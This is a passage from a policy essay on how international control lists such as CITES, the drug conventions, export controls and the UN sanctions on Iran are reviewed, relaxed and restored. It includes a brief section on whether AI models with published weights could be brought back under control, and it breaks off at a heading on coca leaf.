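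The committees wanted to choose species only after every second conference, roughly once in six years. Most volunteers come forward in the first three years. The Secretariat also warned that if few did so, the committees would normally have to wait another three years before choosing other species, and the number of reviews could fall further. The six-year cycle also made the 2023 failure more serious, because it leaves few chances to make up for a missed start.

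### Reviews with someone responsible for them

The Wassenaar states review their control lists every year. Governments submit proposals, their technical experts negotiate over the following months, and the states adopt the agreed changes by consensus at a meeting usually held in December. No country has to volunteer to write a report on an entry before the group can discuss it. Exporters identify many of the obsolete entries, because a company that loses sales because of an unnecessary licence requirement has good reason to bring the evidence to its government. This helps explain why the states have repeatedly raised the computer thresholds.

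Under the same arrangement, states neglect entries that cost no powerful company much money. An academic laboratory may find a control just as burdensome but is less likely to have staff who follow the negotiations. The states also don't have to reconsider every entry at an annual meeting, and because they decide by consensus, one government can keep an entry that all the others want to remove.

American law on dangerous pathogens is stricter about who must review the list. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the health department to keep a list of "select agents", the germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government and screen their staff. The department must review and republish the list at least every two years. It must consider how an agent affects people,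 how contagious it is and whether treatments and vaccines work against it. The agriculture department has a similar duty for threats to animals and plants.

In December 2024, the two departments issued rules removing several agents, including three species of *Brucella*. These bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease that people usually catch from livestock or unpasteurised milk. The case for removal was that brucellosis rarely kills people and is treatable with antibiotics. The bacteria already circulate in some American wildlife, including bison, elk and feral pigs, so securing laboratory samples does not prevent people from obtaining them. The security rules also made it harder to develop better vaccines for livestock and wildlife.

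Those arguments concern how much the control achieves as well as how dangerous the bacteria are. *Brucella* was no less infectious than when the government first listed it, so a review that looked only at the harm it can do might have kept it on the list. The criteria in the 2002 law direct officials to consider treatments too.

The comparison with CITES is limited because the American departments can change their list by issuing a rule, without needing other governments' votes, and have permanent staff for the programme. A two-year interval in law also doesn't guarantee a decision every two years, because drafting a rule and consulting the public can take longer. Still, Congress made particular departments responsible for the review, so it doesn't depend on volunteers.

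### What makes a review lead to removals

Assigning a named reviewer would probably do the most to improve the CITES procedure, since 42 of the 133 animal reviews ended because nobody volunteered. Range states could still have the first chance to volunteer. If none did within a year, the Secretariat could hire a specialist and set a deadline for the report. The deadline should apply to volunteers too, or a government could keep a listing in place by offering to review it and never finishing.

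The reviewer needs a budget that does not depend on donations. If a treaty pays for reviews only when a government offers money, donors can influence which listings are reviewed. A fixed share of the treaty's regular budget would prevent that, and it would have kept the 2023 cycle on schedule. It would also force the parties to consider how many listings they can afford to review. They could afford to review a list of 50 drugs every five years, but a list of thousands of species would need either much more money or a quick screening to pick out the likely errors.

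Finally, a treaty should require its parties to decide on the reviewer's recommendations. Under the 2013 CITES rules, the parties had to vote on a recommended change even if no range state supported it. This doesn't guarantee a removal, as the junglefowl and the blood pheasant show, but it prevents a recommendation from being dropped without a vote. A treaty could also require governments to give reasons when they reject the reviewer's advice, so that the next reviewer knows what evidence was missing.

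Even then, if 150 parties vote under the two-thirds rule, 51 of them can block a removal that an independent review has recommended. The parties could instead agree that a recommended removal takes effect unless a majority votes against it, in which case opponents would need 76 votes. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets some recommended changes take effect if no state objects. The control could not lapse by accident, because it would end only after a reviewer had examined the evidence and recommended removing the item. But the reviewer would have much more power, and governments that now treat the reviews as harmless would have a strong reason to fight over who carried them out.

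## The view that controls should be relaxed on conditions and return if these fail

People who favour conditional relaxation want to learn what traders would do without a ban by easing it slightly and watching what happens, while keeping a way to restore it.

Suppose the parrots whose numbers grow by 300 a year under a ban move to a lighter level, with a quota of 50 exports a year. Inspectors can then see whether traders keep to the quota and whether unmarked birds turn up in markets. If smugglers take another 100 birds a year, the population still grows by 150 a year while the parties find out. If the parties had lifted all controls and trappers had taken 500 a year, the population would have shrunk by 200 a year, or 600 in three years. The limited opening does less harm if it goes wrong, and it gives the parties evidence they could not get from surveys under the ban.

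The first relaxation also needs less evidence if controls can be restored. A government that thinks the parrots probably still need protection can agree to a trial if it trusts that the ban will return should the trial fail, and the country that protected the birds earns some money sooner. But a quota of 50 may not attract the organised traders who would appear if exports were unlimited. Each step provides good evidence mainly about the next small step, so a cautious version of this view needs several steps.

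### What returns automatically under CITES

Annex 4 of CITES Resolution Conf. 9.24 contains a partial snapback. When the parties move a species from Appendix I to Appendix II with an export quota, the quota is part of their decision. If they set it for a limited period, it falls to zero when the period ends and stays there until they agree on a new one. Deadlock at a conference therefore stops the exports, even though the species remains in Appendix II.

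The remaining safeguards depend on someone acting. If a party or a scientific committee reports that a country is breaking its quota or neglecting the management it promised, the Secretariat first tries to settle the matter. If that fails, the Standing Committee, which runs the treaty's business between conferences, may recommend that all parties suspend trade with the country in CITES-listed species. The suspension could cover its orchids and reptile skins too, so the country could lose far more than it gained by exceeding one quota.

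| Arrangement | What sets it off | What happens without a new decision | What still needs a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited CITES quota | The end date | The quota falls to zero | A new quota, by the conference |
| CITES compliance procedure | A reported breach that the Secretariat cannot resolve | Nothing | Trade suspension, recommended by the Standing Committee; return to Appendix I, by a two-thirds vote |
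| CITES review of a quota | A scientific committee finds a problem | The committee must ask Switzerland, the depositary, for a proposal | The remedy, by a two-thirds vote |
| Resolution 2231 on Iran | A participant reports a significant breach | Earlier UN sanctions return after 30 days | Continued relief, by a Security Council resolution |

Returning a species to Appendix I takes the same majority as the original downgrade, so a minority can keep it in Appendix II even after the conditions of the downgrade have failed. A party that accepted the downgrade because it thought the decision was reversible may be unable to get it reversed.

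These procedures apply only to species that moved with a quota or another special measure. No special procedure exists for moving a species back if it moved because nobody wanted to buy it, although buyers may appear later.

### The elephants downgraded from 1997

The parties moved the African elephant to Appendix I in 1989, which banned international trade in its ivory. They later acknowledged in CITES's *Consideration of proposals for the transfer of African elephant populations* that some countries' populations might not have met the criteria for Appendix I at the time. Under that resolution, a panel of up to six experts had to review any proposal to move a population down from Appendix I. The panel examined how many elephants the country had, how it managed them and how it controlled ivory, including whether it could stop ivory poached in other countries from passing through.

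In 1997 Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe persuaded the parties to move their elephant populations to Appendix II. According to *Global Trends and Factors Associated with the Illegal Killing of Elephants* (Burn, Underwood and Blanc, 2011), the three countries argued that some of their herds were healthy and well managed, and that limited ivory sales would pay for conservation and benefit local people. South Africa's population followed in 2000.

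The move allowed ivory sales only if each was separately approved. In 1999 the three countries sold government ivory stocks to Japan. The effect on poaching is unknown because there was no system for measuring poaching before the sale. CITES then set up Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), which began collecting data in 2002, so that the effects of any later sale could be seen.

The second sale took six years to arrange. The parties approved it in 2002 on condition that the treaty's officials first verify the buyers' controls. In 2005 the Standing Committee refused to accept China as a buyer because so much illegal ivory went there, and in 2007 a second Chinese request failed on a six-to-six vote. The committee approved China in July 2008. That autumn China bought 62 tons and Japan 45 tons from the four southern African countries. The ivory came from elephants that had died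 naturally or been culled by officials. The parties also agreed to a nine-year bar on proposals for further sales from the four populations.

The listing's annotation let the Standing Committee stop the trade if a buyer or seller broke the rules, or if the trade had "proven detrimental impacts" on other elephant populations. Anyone relying on the second ground had to show that the sale had harmed those populations.

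### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

Supporters of the sale expected legal ivory to take customers away from poachers. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, weigh that effect against two others. Legal ivory can make smuggling easier by making poached ivory harder to detect, and open sales may persuade new buyers that owning ivory is acceptable. A journalist they quote found that dealers in China kept the official identity cards when they sold carvings, then used the cards to pass off poached ivory as legal. Theory alone cannot determine whether these two effects outweigh the first.

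Hsiang and Sekar measured the result with MIKE's poaching index, which is the share of dead elephants found at a site that were killed illegally. A larger herd or a more thorough search should raise both the number of illegal kills found and the total number of dead elephants found, so neither should change the index much. They analysed 562 annual readings from 77 sites in 38 African and Asian countries between 2003 and 2013. After removing each site's average, they looked for a jump in 2008 that the existing trend could not explain.

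The index averaged 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from then on. After allowing for trends, Hsiang and Sekar estimated that it jumped by 0.13 in 2008 itself. Suppose that 34 of every 100 dead elephants had been poached and 66 had died of other causes. For the index to reach 0.47 with other deaths unchanged, monitors would have to find about 59 poached elephants, a rise of roughly 72 per cent. Hsiang and Sekar estimated a rise in poaching of 66 per cent, because slightly fewer elephants died of other causes in 2008. They also estimated that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent.

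Their data do not show exactly when the jump happened. The announcement came in July, so the 2008 figure includes about six months before it. CITES had monthly data but did not release them, because of its agreements with the countries where elephants live.

In CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), the monitoring programme's advisers rejected the study. They drew on critiques by Underwood, a member of the group, including one written with Burn. They said that poaching had been climbing since 2006, before the parties agreed to the sale, and did not jump in 2008. They objected that Hsiang and Sekar gave a site with a few carcasses as much influence as one with hundreds, and said that the jump disappeared once the analysis accounted for the number of carcasses found. They also listed other possible causes, including the financial crisis and the nine-year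 bar on further sales.

In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) replied that weighting each year by its carcass count biases the result, because extra poaching increases the count and therefore the year's weight. When they instead weighted each site by its average count over the whole period, the jump was 0.128, almost the same as before. They also noted that the bar on further sales dated from 2007, and that they had found no comparable jump in Chinese purchases of gold, jewellery or diamonds.

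In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, Do, Levchenko and Ma found the 2008 jump only at sites with few carcasses, where a single judgement by a ranger can change the index greatly. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one as poached can double the index from one-third to two-thirds. They calculated that reclassifying seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found that year, all at the smallest sites, would make the jump statistically insignificant. This doesn't show that rangers made such errors. In a revised version of their paper, Hsiang and Sekar found a jump of similar size at sites of different scales, so the two teams disagree about where poaching rose.

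Prices don't settle the question either. Do and his colleagues found no marked change in the price of raw ivory in China or sub-Saharan Africa in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar's model allows for flat prices, because new demand pushes them up while cheaper smuggling pushes them down. That explanation works better for China than for Africa, where both changes should lead dealers to pay poachers more. Still, the comparison rests on fewer than 5,000 price records for raw ivory since 1970, which may be too few to reveal a sudden change in one year.

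Other research makes it less likely that the increase had a single cause. *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty, national corruption* (2019) links poaching to conditions in each country as well as to the price of ivory. Rhino poaching also surged from 2007, under a complete ban on the horn trade, according to *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures* (2024). The sale did not produce the visible fall in poaching its supporters had hoped for, but it is still unclear whether the sale caused some of the increase.

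If it did, the mistake did serious harm. *Drivers and facilitators of the illegal killing of elephants* (2023) estimates that the number of African elephants has fallen by about 30 per cent since 2006. Yet a power that required proof of harm was of little use while specialists disagreed about whether there had been a jump. In 2016 thirteen governments proposed returning the four populations to Appendix I. IWMC advised parties to vote against the proposal, and it failed.

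### Vicuñas and crocodiles

Supporters of conditional trade usually point to the vicuña, a wild relative of the llama with very fine wool. Hunters had reduced it to perhaps 10,000 animals by the 1960s, and CITES put it in Appendix I. From 1987 the parties moved selected populations to Appendix II on condition that people sold only wool shorn from live animals. Several hundred thousand vicuñas now live in the Andes.

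Villagers who shear a vicuña can release it and shear it again, so they have a reason to protect it from poachers, who still kill vicuñas for their wool. This ties trade to the animals' survival more closely than selling tusks from dead elephants does. But vicuña numbers had begun to recover under the ban, before trade reopened, so the case is good evidence that limited trade need not stop a recovery but weaker evidence that trade caused one.

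Crocodiles are a better example of relaxing controls in stages. Most of the wild eggs and young animals that ranchers take to raise for skins would have died anyway. Under a 1981 resolution, parties could move a population to Appendix II for ranching if ranching benefited the wild animals and buyers could distinguish the products from those of protected populations. Zimbabwe used this route in 1983 and Australia in 1985. In 1994, Australia obtained a listing without the ranching restriction.

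The IUCN/SSC Crocodile Specialist Group's *Ranching and Trade in Ranched Specimens of Species Transferred from Appendix I* (2011) calls ranching "a safe transition strategy from total protection to managed use". In Australia's Northern Territory, ranchers took eggs weighing 5 to 6 tonnes a year from a wild population weighing around 10,000 tonnes. The group promotes ranching, but it also reports a failure in Madagascar, where exporters passed off wild-caught crocodiles as ranched ones and the Standing Committee had to intervene.

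The conditions can also be so strict that countries rarely try to meet them. By the time of the group's report, a country seeking a downgrade for ranching had to show a benefit to the wild population, whereas the ordinary route required only adequate safeguards against harm. Over three conferences, the parties received only one ranching proposal, for Cuba's American crocodiles. If the parties to a treaty want governments to try a limited relaxation first, they should not make it harder to obtain than a full one.

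### How UN sanctions on Iran returned

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and UN Security Council Resolution 2231 provided for lifting the Council's sanctions on Iran. The resolution let any participant in the deal (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union or Iran) report "significant non-performance" to the Council. According to UN News (2025), the Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned.

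A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions. Here the Security Council voted on whether to continue the relief, so a veto would have helped to bring the sanctions back. Russia and China could support the relief but could not keep it in place by themselves.

The right to trigger the return mattered as much as the voting rule. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, but most Council members considered it no longer a participant, and the UN did not restore them.

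France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025. South Korea, as president of the Council, put forward a draft that would have kept the earlier resolutions, adopted between 2006 and 2015, terminated, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 19 September, the draft received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations record. It needed nine in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese draft that would have delayed the resolutions' return until 18 April 2026, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025).

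The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. They include an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and restrictions on missile development and nuclear technology, according to Massoud (2025) in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*.

The snapback mechanism was due to expire in October 2025. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the three European governments offered to extend it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to nuclear inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Without an extension, they had to act before the deadline, because Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions proposed after it. An expiry date on snapback can therefore provoke its use when the parties might otherwise have kept negotiating.

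Governments still disagree about the legal effect of the return. According to the United Nations record of 26 September, supporters told the Council that the UN Charter obliges every member to comply. Mishra (2025) reports in *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote* that Iran called the move "lacking any legal or logical justification". In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China told the UN that they considered the return invalid and Resolution 2231 expired. Snapback avoided a veto in the Council but could not make Russian or Chinese officials enforce the sanctions.

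### What makes a return workable

The elephant dispute shows why parties should agree on the trigger before they relax a control. In 2007 they could have decided how to weight small sites and agreed to stop further sales if the poaching index stayed above 0.45 for two years. Nobody would have had to prove what caused a rise in poaching. But Namibia could lose its trade because of corruption in another country, so a trigger that is easy to measure may be unfair to a country that kept its promises.

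Resolution 2231 avoided the need for proof by letting each participant judge whether there had been a serious breach. That made the return of sanctions hard to block but gave Iran less assurance that compliance would prevent it. Investors face the same uncertainty if one government's complaint can close the market within a month, so a rancher may not build incubators and a bank may not finance a factory.

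Monitoring has to start before governments relax a control, to give a baseline for comparison, as the 1999 ivory sale showed. It also has to continue through a dispute. After the UN sanctions returned, Iran planned to suspend a cooperation agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor its nuclear activities. Governments that restore a control in response to a breach may learn less about what the other side is doing.

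Someone must also be willing to start the process of restoring controls. The three European governments did so knowing that Iran might retaliate. A CITES party that reports a neighbour risks a quarrel over a species its own voters may not know. An independent monitor with a duty to report would help, but if restoring the controls still needs a two-thirds vote, the monitor can only start another debate.

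Even if controls return promptly, they may not restore the earlier situation. Ivory lasts for generations, so traders can pass off poached ivory as part of the 107 tons sold in 2008 long after such sales stop. Engineers keep what they learned even after sanctions are restored. Snapback works best when the control can still reach most of the item and the harm done during the trial is small or repairable.

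### Whether published AI models can be brought back under control

An AI model whose developer has published its weights mostly fails that condition. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. If a treaty relaxed its control on a dangerous capability and a developer then published a model with that capability, governments could later ban further distribution and order websites to remove the files, but they could not recall copies people had already downloaded and often would not know who had them. Any remaining copy could also be duplicated without limit, unlike a stock of ivory carvings, which shrinks with each sale.

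A restored control could still do some good. Large models need expensive hardware, so governments could require companies that rent out computing power to refuse to run a listed model. They could also bar its developer from publishing a more capable successor. These measures might slow careless or poorly funded users, but they would do less against someone who owned the necessary computers and had kept a copy of the model.

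The position is different if people use a model only through the developer's computers, without receiving the weights. The developer can log requests, limit access to approved users and withdraw the service within hours. Parties to a treaty could open access in stages, first to vetted researchers and then to the public, and close it again if monitors found serious misuse. This would give them the evidence that conditional relaxation is meant to provide, as long as nobody stole the weights and no other developer published an equivalent model.

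Permission to publish the weights should therefore come last, if at all. A clause restoring the control after publication would mainly affect future models and law-abiding companies, so it would be a poor reason to accept weaker evidence of safety. Drafters would have to judge publication by the same standard as an irreversible removal, even if the capability stayed on the control schedule.

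## Whether control lists only grow

Arguments for expiry dates and scheduled reviews usually assume that items are easier to add to a control list than to remove, so obsolete listings accumulate. If that is true, a treaty that keeps listings in force by default needs an additional way to remove obsolete ones; otherwise, the ordinary procedure of proposal and vote may be enough. Official records provide strong evidence that most lists grow, but much less evidence about how many listings are obsolete.

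### Counting additions and removals

The CITES parties added 77 species to the treaty's appendices in Samarkand in late 2025, according to the research institute IISD. They also deleted two species, moved two others down from Appendix I to Appendix II and relaxed one zero quota.

The drug lists have also grown recently. In March 2025 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs added six substances, according to UNODC (2025). HHC, a relative of THC, and the muscle relaxant carisoprodol went into the 1971 schedules, and the other four went into the 1961 schedules. A year later the Commission added two synthetic opioids under the 1961 convention and a synthetic cannabinoid under the 1971 convention (UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control*, 2026). Neither session appears to have removed or downgraded any substance.

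The Rotterdam Convention's list had 17 additions between 2011 and 2023, by a count of the decisions in the UK government's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2024) and the convention's own archive. One of these extended the existing entry for tributyltin compounds, which covered pesticides, to industrial uses as well.

| Regime | Period | Added | Removed or relaxed | Source |
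|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 convention | March 2025 and March 2026 sessions | 6 substances | None reported | UNODC; UNODC |
| 1971 convention | March 2025 and March 2026 sessions | 3 substances | None reported | UNODC; UNODC |
| CITES | 2025 conference | 77 species | 2 deleted, 2 moved down, 1 zero quota relaxed | IISD |
| Rotterdam Convention | 2011–2023 | 17 | None; one entry merged into a broader one | UK government |
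| Stockholm Convention | – | Not counted | Not counted | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | – | Not counted | Not counted | – |

The drug figures cover only two sessions, and drugs sometimes move down. Cannabis left Schedule IV of the 1961 convention in 2020. The United Nations' *Lists of Substances in the Schedules* (1976) lists THC in Schedule I of the 1971 convention, but by 2020 it was in Schedule II, so at some point two-thirds of the Commission agreed to relax its control. No official running total of such moves seems to exist. A researcher could compile most of this total by comparing the original lists with the United Nations' *Schedules of the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971* (2024).

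CITES has a longer record, which Watters and Cassey (2026) analysed in *Fifty years of CITES listings*. They covered every proposal since 1975 to add species to Appendices I and II, along with later transfers and deletions. About 41,426 species were in the two appendices in 2025. The parties had removed fewer than 2 per cent of the species they had ever listed, and had not deleted or moved down any species listed in roughly the past 30 years.

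Most species on the CITES list were added as part of whole families, not one at a time. About 85 per cent of the listings were made before 1977, without formal criteria. Orchids alone account for about 29,000 species (CITES, 2024), roughly 70 per cent of the total. The 77 species added in Samarkand lengthened the list by less than 0.2 per cent.

CITES Appendix III, to which a single country can add a species without anyone else's agreement, may be an exception to the pattern of control lists only growing. According to *Strengthening Global Trade Regulation Through Targeted Listings on CITES Appendix III*, a preprint by Watters and Cassey, countries have added 2,203 species to it since 1975, but it contained only 519 in January 2024. About three-quarters have left. The country that listed a species can also withdraw it without a vote, which might explain why so many are gone. But some species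 left because the parties moved them up to the stricter Appendix I or II. The totals don't separate these moves from withdrawals, so they don't show how often countries gave up a control they no longer needed.

### Why growth alone proves nothing

A list should grow if the number of hazards grows. In March 2026 the Commission listed newly developed drugs that WHO had linked to serious health risks, including deaths. WHO knew of no recognised medical use for them. Those additions would have been justified whether or not the rest of the list was out of date.

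The CITES list may even be too short. In *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*, Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023) searched the Red List assessments of 38,245 threatened or near threatened species for evidence of use and trade. They judged that international trade was likely to threaten 2,211 of them. Of these, 904 (41 per cent) were not in any CITES appendix, including 370 that were endangered or critically endangered. They had too little information to judge another 6,585 species.

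The fact that many listed species are in no danger does not show that the lists only grow, either. In a comparison that Switzerland submitted to the 2022 conference (CITES, 2022), 9,639 listed species had a Red List assessment, and 3,888 of these (40 per cent) were of least concern. About 28,300 others, most of them orchids and their relatives, had no assessment. Some of the least-concern species are lookalikes of threatened ones, and others may be safe because CITES restricts the trade. *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* notes that CITES regulates trade, so its appendices need not match the Red List.

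### The share of listings that are obsolete

The share of listed items that no longer meet the criteria for listing is a better test of the ratchet claim. A list of 10,000 items with 200 obsolete entries is in better condition than a list of 100 items with 50, even though it has four times as many obsolete entries.

One of CITES's official objectives is that the appendices should correctly reflect the status and needs of species. In 2022 a CITES paper still gave the baseline for this objective as "to be determined". CITES (2025) then reported that, in the periodic reviews completed since the 2007 conference, 73 per cent of species appear to have met the criteria for their appendix and 27 per cent did not.

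The 27 per cent cannot be applied to the whole list, because the reviewed species were not a random sample. Some of the species that failed may have needed stricter control. The result also depends heavily on which reviews are counted, since half of the completed animal reviews led to a proposal to delete the species or move it to a lighter level of control.

A simple model shows how a list could reach such a share. Suppose that each year a share *h* of the valid listings becomes obsolete, and the parties remove a share *r* of the obsolete ones. They replace each removed item with a new, valid one, so the list stays the same length. The obsolete share stops changing at *h*/(*h* + *r*), because at that point the parties remove as many listings each year as become obsolete.

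If 750 items on a list of 1,000 are obsolete, with *h* at 3 per cent and *r* at 1 per cent, the parties remove 7.5 obsolete items a year on average. Each year, 3 per cent of the 250 valid items, also 7.5, become obsolete. The list therefore stays 75 per cent obsolete for as long as those rates last. In the table, *h* stays at 3 per cent and every listing is valid at the start.

| Share of obsolete listings removed each year | Average time an obsolete listing stays | Obsolete after 10 years | Obsolete after 20 years | Obsolete in the long run |
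|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| 3% | 33 years | 23% | 35% | 50% |
| 10% | 10 years | 17% | 22% | 23% |

The three lists look fairly similar in the first ten years, so one measurement isn't enough to distinguish a well-kept list from a neglected one. If the parties remove 10 per cent of obsolete listings a year, the share of listings that are obsolete eventually settles close to 27 per cent. If they remove only 1 per cent a year, the share reaches 27 per cent after about 11 years and keeps rising towards 75 per cent.

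Growth can also hide a build-up of obsolete listings. If the parties add enough valid items to lengthen the list by a share *g* each year, the obsolete share settles at *h*/(*h* + *r* + *g*). With *h* at 3 per cent, *r* at 1 per cent and *g* at 2 per cent, half the list ends up obsolete, compared with three-quarters if there were no growth. Once the share has settled, however, the number of obsolete listings still rises by 2 per cent a year.

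The small share of species that CITES has removed is weak evidence of a ratchet, because the removal rate *r* in the model is a share of the obsolete listings, not of the whole list. If only 2 per cent of listings had ever become obsolete, removing nearly 2 per cent of the list would have cleared almost all the obsolete ones.

Listings probably become obsolete at very different speeds. A drug's effects do not change over time, so its listing becomes obsolete mainly through better evidence or a new medical use. Controls on computers become obsolete much faster. If 20 per cent of valid listings became obsolete each year and 10 per cent of obsolete ones were removed, two-thirds of the list would end up obsolete. A list of AI capabilities would probably age more like computer controls than drug listings, so a removal procedure that is adequate for drugs could leave it mostly out of date.

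### Why obsolete listings might stay

Rules that apply equally to additions and removals can make every kind of change rare, but they can't by themselves explain why additions are common and removals are not. A two-thirds voting rule protects items already on the list, but it makes adding an item just as hard as removing one. The United Nations' *Convention on psychotropic substances* (2024) also uses a single notification procedure for additions, transfers and deletions.

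A two-thirds rule can contribute to a ratchet if one side tries more often. Watters and Cassey found that 77 per cent of the CITES listing proposals that governments resubmitted after a failure eventually passed, typically after three or four conferences. Suppose any proposal to add or remove an item has a one-in-three chance of passing at each conference, regardless of earlier results. Supporters who bring an addition to four conferences have about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and removing the item then takes another two-thirds vote. A government that seeks a removal once and gives up has a 33 per cent chance.

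People who want additions will probably be more persistent than those who want removals. Challender and colleagues describe how some campaign groups draft CITES proposals themselves and then look for a government to submit them. Nobody has the standing job of doing this for removals. Exporters sometimes have a motive to seek them, but not for species that nobody is eager to trade, and the periodic reviews often lack a volunteer to carry them out.

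The drug conventions have a similar gap. UNODC runs an early warning system that collects reports of new drugs and their harms, and WHO uses its data to decide what to review. The review agenda for October 2026 consists of seven substances up for possible control, according to UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026). No obvious counterpart searches for listed drugs that have proved less harmful than governments feared. When WHO revised the guidance for its drug reviews, it said in a paper that it did not expect the revision to lead to substances being removed from control, although it did expect more precise assessments in future.

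For species that attract little controversy, the shortage of proposals seems to be a bigger obstacle to removal or downgrading than the vote. The CITES parties adopted 26 of the 31 deletions and downgrades that came out of the animal reviews. If the required two-thirds majority were the main obstacle, many more would probably have failed.

Fear of blame is a more plausible explanation when the animal is famous. A delegate who votes to reopen the rhino horn trade can expect criticism if poaching rises, whereas few people will notice the cost of an unnecessary permit. Challender and colleagues note that iconic species tend to attract support for trade restrictions. In Samarkand the parties released the bontebok but refused to relax controls on giraffes and rhinos. Those decisions are consistent with fear of blame, but rhinos also face far more poaching than bontebok do, so the delegates may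 have been responding to that risk. Separating the two explanations would require comparing species with similar risks but different levels of fame.

There is less evidence that institutions keep items listed because their own work depends on the listings. Secretariat staff, enforcement agencies and campaign groups all do work that exists because of the lists, but a longer list also gives them more to do with the same money. According to IISD, delegates in Samarkand discussed the need for more capacity to handle the growing workload of CITES and its Secretariat. Officials with a growing workload have a reason to welcome a shorter list, and the CITES Secretariat cannot propose deletions or vote on them.

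### The case that slow removal is deliberate

People who want removal to be harder than listing can reply that much of this delay is intended. The precautionary measures in CITES Resolution Conf. 9.24 may give the parties good reason to keep some of the species in the periodic reviews' 27 per cent where they are. A listing should count as obsolete only if it no longer meets the test for listing and also meets the test for removal.

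If 3 per cent of valid listings become obsolete each year, and this caution keeps each one on the list for exactly six more years, the model gives a list that is about 15 per cent obsolete at any time. Six years is roughly the time CITES requires between leaving Appendix I and leaving the lists. A government worried about extinction could reasonably accept that, but it would be much harder to defend the average wait of a century implied by a removal rate of 1 per cent a year.

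Supporters of slow removal can also explain why no species listed in the past 30 years has moved down. Listings made under the present criteria, adopted in 1994, may have been better founded than earlier ones, and sharks and timber trees need decades to recover. But Watters and Cassey also found that the parties made many Appendix II listings under those criteria without the support of the Secretariat or of the expert analyses by IUCN and TRAFFIC. The experts may have been wrong about some of these listings. For all of them to be justified today, though, either the experts must have been wrong or conditions must have worsened since in every case.

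### What data would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would come from independent reviewers checking a random sample of listings against the test for removal. If they examined 200 listings and found 27 per cent obsolete, the true figure would probably be within about six percentage points of that. For CITES they would have to sample the orchids separately, or about 140 of the 200 species would be orchids. Reviewing the same listings again ten years later would show how fast valid listings become obsolete and how fast the parties remove the ones that were already obsolete.

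To find out why obsolete listings stay, researchers would also need to compare how often governments propose relaxing controls with how often they propose tightening them, and how often each kind of proposal succeeds. A lack of proposals to relax controls would suggest that governments have little incentive to make them, while frequent proposals that failed despite good evidence would suggest that the voting rule or fear of blame was the obstacle. CITES reports that its parties adopted changes for 2,378 of the 3,163 species proposed at its conferences from 1997 to 2022, but these totals do not separate stricter controls from lighter ones. CITES also keeps a history of every species and group it has ever listed, which researchers could draw on for the comparison.

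Governments have shown less interest in measuring obsolete listings than in finding missing ones. In 2023 the CITES Secretariat proposed counting the listed species that international trade was unlikely to threaten. New Zealand objected that the count would include lookalike species, and China argued that this and a companion measure "lack scientific rigor". The European Union supported both measures. By early 2025, the most popular draft measure was instead the share of trade-threatened species that the appendices already cover (CITES 2025). That would reveal gaps in the list but not obsolete entries, and the Secretariat thought it premature to adopt even that measure without an agreed method.

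## Whether a harmless item can stay listed for what it can be turned into

Anyone counting obsolete listings has to decide how to treat an item that does little harm itself but can be made into something dangerous. The coca leaf is the clearest recent example. In 2023 Bolivia, with Colombia's support, asked WHO to review the leaf's place in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, which also lists cocaine. Two years later, WHO's Expert Committee accepted that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea does not appear to pose a particularly serious risk to public health, but it recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I.

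Governments originally listed coca leaf because people chewed it. WHO's expert committee discussed coca chewing in 1952 and 1954 and concluded that it was a form of addiction. The 1961 convention then called for an end to the practice within 25 years, according to the Transnational Institute (TNI, 2025), which campaigns for drug policy reform. In 1992 the committee gave a different reason for keeping the leaf listed: cocaine is readily extractable from it. Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca Chronicles*, note that the committee reached this conclusion without a new study.

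### What the review found

WHO hired four teams of academics to review the research on coca leaf and published their draft in September 2025. A summary of the WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence's *Coca leaf* (2025) reports low acute toxicity in animals and no fatal overdoses from traditional use. The few ethnographic studies did not link the leaf to significant dependence or abuse, although high-dose extracts can have cocaine-like effects in animals. Dried leaves contain 0.11 to 1.02 per cent cocaine.

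Filter's *WHO Review* quotes the draft's finding that research "did not reveal evidence of clinically meaningful public health harms" from using coca leaf. The reviewers found good evidence that efforts to control coca had substantially harmed public health.

The committee's own assessment, reprinted in the American drug regulator's notice *International Drug Scheduling* (FDA, 2026), was more cautious. The committee cited a study of more than 1,300 people who chewed coca, in which 2.3 per cent of those who had ever chewed it met a standard definition of dependence. It noted that chewing can produce blood levels of cocaine that overlap with those from inhaling or injecting the drug. It also warned that laboratories may not be able to tell coca leaf from cocaine in samples from overdose cases, which makes the lack of recorded deaths less reassuring. But it described the known adverse effects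 of chewing as limited.

### Why the committee kept the leaf in Schedule I

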